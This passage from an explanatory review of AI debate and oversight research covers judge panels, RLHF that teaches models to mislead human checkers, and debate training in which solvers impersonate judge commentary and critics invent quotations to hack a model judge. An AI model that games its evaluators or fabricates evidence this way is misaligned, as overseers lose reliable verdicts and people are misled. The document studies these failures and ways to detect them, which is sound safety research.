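Diverse panels, whose judges came from five models and were given different demographic personas, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between these changes is highly significant. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Increasing panels from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy for any method tested.

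This supports the argument for diversity but doesn't show which kind matters, because the panels varied both the models and the personas. Diverse panels were also more accurate before the debate, and their members more often ignored a false belief the researchers had assigned. Discussion may have helped partly because some judges already knew the answer and told the others. The researchers did not test diverse panels that voted without discussion, so it is unclear whether the judges needed to talk.

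A panel of judges can be useful even when it fails to agree. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of language models to judge 60 debates, and only 38.3% of the jury's decisions were unanimous. The paper then based its main conclusions on evidence that didn't need a judge. With a single judge, the researchers would have had less reason to doubt the verdicts.

The number of votes needed can also reflect which error is worse. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the rule for capital trials in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law. A majority of one was enough to acquit, but conviction required a majority of two. Judges could also change their vote from conviction to acquittal, but not the reverse. An evaluator who thinks accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one could likewise require a larger majority for acceptance, though this would mean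 rejecting more true claims.

None of these panels faced a debater that had learned to exploit its members. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that a particular judge would get wrong. A direct test of the case for diverse juries would train a debater to persuade one judge of false claims, then present the same arguments to a panel of different models. If the other judges rejected them, the jury would have blocked the attack. The test would then need to train the debater against the whole panel, since it might find an error that all the members share.

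## What happens when agents are trained to convince a judge

Suppose a judge rejects 95% of an agent's false claims and accepts the other 5% because the arguments for them happen to contain an authoritative phrase that always persuades it. If the agent is then trained with the judge's verdicts as the reward, it learns to use the phrase in nearly every argument, and the judge accepts almost every false claim. The judge hasn't changed, and the 95% figure was accurate before training, but it no longer applies because the agent now makes different arguments.

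### Training on human approval

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing by asking people to check answers from before and after the training.

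In one task, a small language model (Llama-2-7B) chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 people who checked its answers had the text and three minutes per question. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the researchers gave a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

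| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the one written before training passed 58.3%, but the student accepted only the one written after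 training.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and dispute that this was ordinary training. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding correct.

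They then gave both the model and the reward model the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn, but the newer model or the reasoning also mattered.

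Wen replied that human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments hadn't read the whole story either. But those judges had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's objections. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes, and they didn't repeat the human checks. The table is still a valid record of how these particular models affected people, but their criticism makes its figures a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The effect is probably smaller when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can identify it.

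### A critic in the training loop

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their model a better chance of learning the truth. In work published in August 2026, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The larger model started slightly below this score and soon passed it. The researchers knew the answers but, in the debate runs, used them only for measurement.

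For each problem, the model first writes a solution. The same model, given different instructions, then criticises the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both roles can reason privately before they write. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, so six favourable verdicts give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards train the model.

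For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver without a critic and, separately, with the true answers as the reward. Training with the true answers shows roughly the best result this training could achieve.

Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to hack the judge by inserting commentary into its solutions, made to look like the judge's or a critic's. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

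A trick like this can spread faster than mathematical skill, because it works on every problem while most mathematical techniques work on only a few. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth of its original size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems. The model trained to convince the judge lost less of its ability to convince it.

With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed roughly the same for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the impersonation trick. The critic's better objections pointed to steps that the solver had skipped or hadn't justified.

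### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They counted four outcomes: right solutions accepted (TP, for true positives), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and right solutions rejected (FN). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

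It is 1 if every verdict is right, around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The following invented example shows how it changes when a solver learns to fool the judge without getting better at mathematics. In both columns, 70 of 100 solutions are right.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 69 |
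| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 6 | 27 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The MCC shows that the judge's verdicts now contain little information. The reward alone would suggest that the solver had improved enormously. Judge accuracy falls to 72%, which may look respectable but is only two points above what a judge would score by accepting everything. The MCC also falls if a critic hacks the judge into rejecting correct solutions, which counting wrong approvals would not reveal.

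Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training, but the MCC can also fall without hacking. As a solver improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and the judge may find the remaining ones harder to spot. The MCC also depends somewhat on the share of solutions that are right. If the judge in the first column kept the same error rates while the solver went from 70% to 90% right, the MCC would drop from 0.64 to 0.49. In the experiment, accuracy rose only from a little under 67% to about 75%, which by itself would lower such a judge's MCC by about 0.03. In the run without a critic, accuracy also fell and the solver produced solutions that impersonated the judge, so hacking is by far the best explanation there.

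### How much the critic helped

At its peak, the solver got 72.6% of the test problems right without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers were the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth.

This percentage is less precise than it looks. The researchers combined four runs with a critic and three without, but made only one run with true answers. If the best achievable result were 75.9%, the lower end of that run's interval, the critic would have recovered about 65% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

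The two-point gain also matters less than what happens after the peak. Finding the peak requires the true answers, and anyone who has those could use them as the reward. A developer without them has to decide when to stop training without knowing where the peak is, and without a critic, stopping too late gives worse results.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. When Kenton and colleagues added the critic, they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to discover tricks. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, though, and tests between earlier and later versions of the two players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Still, a run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show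 how much of the delay the critic caused.

The critic may also have to learn during training. In preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one. A solver that trains against a fixed critic can learn what that critic misses, much as the confusers learned the weaknesses of the frozen sepsis agents.

### Letting the solver answer back

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself and depended on the debaters. The critic often swayed this judge by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type for emphasis.

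The researchers added a third turn for the solver to rebut the critique. With this weak judge, the MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique and worst with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help the ordinary judge.

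The rebuttal presumably helps because the solver can point out that a quotation is invented. This would also explain why rebuttals changed so few verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critics had not been trained in a way that rewards invention. But the solver also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct in its rebuttals, and the researchers say neither side's later turns were what they had hoped for. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it heard both sides.

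### When the critic hacks the judge

All these results depend on the word limit. Without one, adding a critic moved the hacking from the solver to the critic, which won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that always wins also keeps the solver from improving. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong answers both get no reward, so the solver can't learn to prefer the right ones. The same happens in reverse when a solver convinces the judge of everything.

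As in the pixel game, the player who moves second has an advantage, because the solver's solution has to withstand any objection, while the critic needs only one that works on this judge. The designers intended some of this, since a solution that survives the best available attack is more likely to be right. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as hard as possible. They accept that it may lie because they discard its critiques after training and keep only the solver's first answer.

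Instructions did little to restrain the critic. The usual instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that affected the answer. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over things like whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward also overrode bad instructions, as solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead.

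Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 worked about equally well, though the critic grew more aggressive at 150 and sometimes dominated. But a short limit stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They found limits that worked on problems whose answers they knew. A developer without answers could at least notice from the win rate that a critic was winning nearly every debate, but would find it much harder to notice one that hacked the judge on one problem in ten.

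A further experiment suggests that the judge may be the bottleneck. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. A failed refutation in this setting may therefore reflect the judge's limitations more than the solution's correctness.

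The method also requires the two players to really compete. Since one model plays both, a model already disposed to deceive its developers could hold back when playing the critic. Kenton and colleagues hope to avoid this by starting from a model that isn't misaligned enough to collude, so their results don't show how well the method would supervise a model that would.

### Why similar experiments disagree

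Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to make spurious objections. It called correct solutions incomplete in strong, emotional language. In a four-turn version, it learned to agree with the solver at first, then denounce the solution in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

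A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates, because the solver learns from differences between rewards. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Learning stops only when the judge treats both alike. A developer who wants a better solver might accept this, but someone who wants to rely on the debate itself could not, because most of the successful refutations would be bogus.

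Several differences could explain why the critic caused more trouble in this experiment:

- The problems were easier, and the solver could already do most of them at the start. A critic that sees mostly right solutions, and earns a reward only when the judge rejects one, gets most of its practice at attacking correct work.
- Each turn could run to 768 tokens, nearly four times as long as the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed.
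- The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With a stronger judge, the same decline was slower and less extreme.
- The critic had the last word, whereas Kenton and colleagues gave the solver a rebuttal when they tested a weak judge.

No experiment has varied these possible causes one at a time. Critique length seems the most likely cause, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure when they removed their own length limit.

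Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters for a different purpose in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Theirs was the first such training to significantly improve judges' accuracy, after an earlier attempt had not. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the debaters argued over two possible answers to a reading question, and each had to defend the wrong one half the time. They learned to argue for whichever answer they were assigned, so the gain in judge accuracy doesn't show that they would choose better answers themselves. Assigning sides this way also means that every debate includes a wrong answer for one debater to expose, whereas a critic given a correct solution has no real error to expose and so can't win honestly that way.

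In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers then selected the critiques that most damaged each solution and the solutions that did best against them, which approximates the max-min rule described earlier. They could vary each side's strength by changing the number of samples they selected from, without changing the model. The method cost about $500 per problem, so they used only 28 problems for their main analysis.

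With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best reduced accuracy on programming problems but improved it on visual puzzles. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference overall. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

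This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a frozen critic was no use. However, selection can only pick from what the model already writes. It can't build up a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, over thousands of problems, so the critic has less to keep up with. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its sample was too small to detect modest benefits from a stronger critic, and that these may appear only when the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Both findings may be right, because an ordinary critic could be enough against light optimisation but not against heavy training.

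One of its published examples shows how a refutation can succeed for partly bad reasons. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critic tested the formula on a centre with two branches, each one step long, and accepted the formula's answer of 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic tested the same network and said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because reaching the end of the first branch takes one step and getting from there to the end of the other takes four on average. The stronger critic had found a real counterexample but miscalculated the correct answer. The judge's verdict was right, but equally confident arithmetic would presumably have been just as persuasive against a correct formula.

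### Learning from a judge that makes mistakes

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. In training, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many mistakes they must make while learning.

In this model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. A proposer predicts the answer, exchanges a fixed number of arguments with a responder, and receives the judge's verdict. The right answer is the one the proposer could defend against every possible reply, as in the ∃x ∀y formula. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. Nobody tells them the right answers, so they have to infer them from verdicts on particular exchanges. The researchers count the proposer's wrong predictions.

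Competition can prevent debaters from learning even when the judge never errs. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposing debaters can't learn at all, but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments so as to learn from the verdict, while a debater that wants to win has to choose arguments that will get a verdict in its favor.

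The result about judges that err is more worrying. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems that the best learner (of the kind that makes no random choices) can master with d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right label after each prediction, k wrong labels cost only about k mistakes in the long run. The bound there is

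k + O(√(k × L) + L),

where L, called the Littlestone dimension, measures how hard the problem is when all labels are right.

Suppose there are 10,000 questions, the judge errs on 1% of them, and d and L are both 20. Leaving out constant factors, the ordinary learner makes about 100 + 45 + 20 = 165 mistakes, or less than 2%. The debaters could make around 20 × 100 = 2,000, or 20%. With more questions, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the judge's 1%, but the debaters' may never get near it, because the number of wrong verdicts grows with the number of questions.

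The difference comes from how indirect the feedback is. An ordinary learner given a wrong label is misled about one question and can outweigh that label with others. Debaters use each verdict to infer which judges are still possible, then use this to predict answers to many other questions. One wrong verdict can therefore lead them to infer the wrong judge, and they may make several more mistakes before later verdicts correct the impression.

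This worst-case result shows that such problems exist, but not that mathematics or medicine is one of them. The model also allows only yes-or-no answers and treats the wrong verdicts as arbitrary accidents. In real training, the number of wrong verdicts depends partly on the debaters, who earn rewards for causing them. A developer who measures the judge's error rate before training and uses it in a bound like this one may therefore start with too small a k. The developer would need to measure the error rate again as the agents learn, using questions with known answers.
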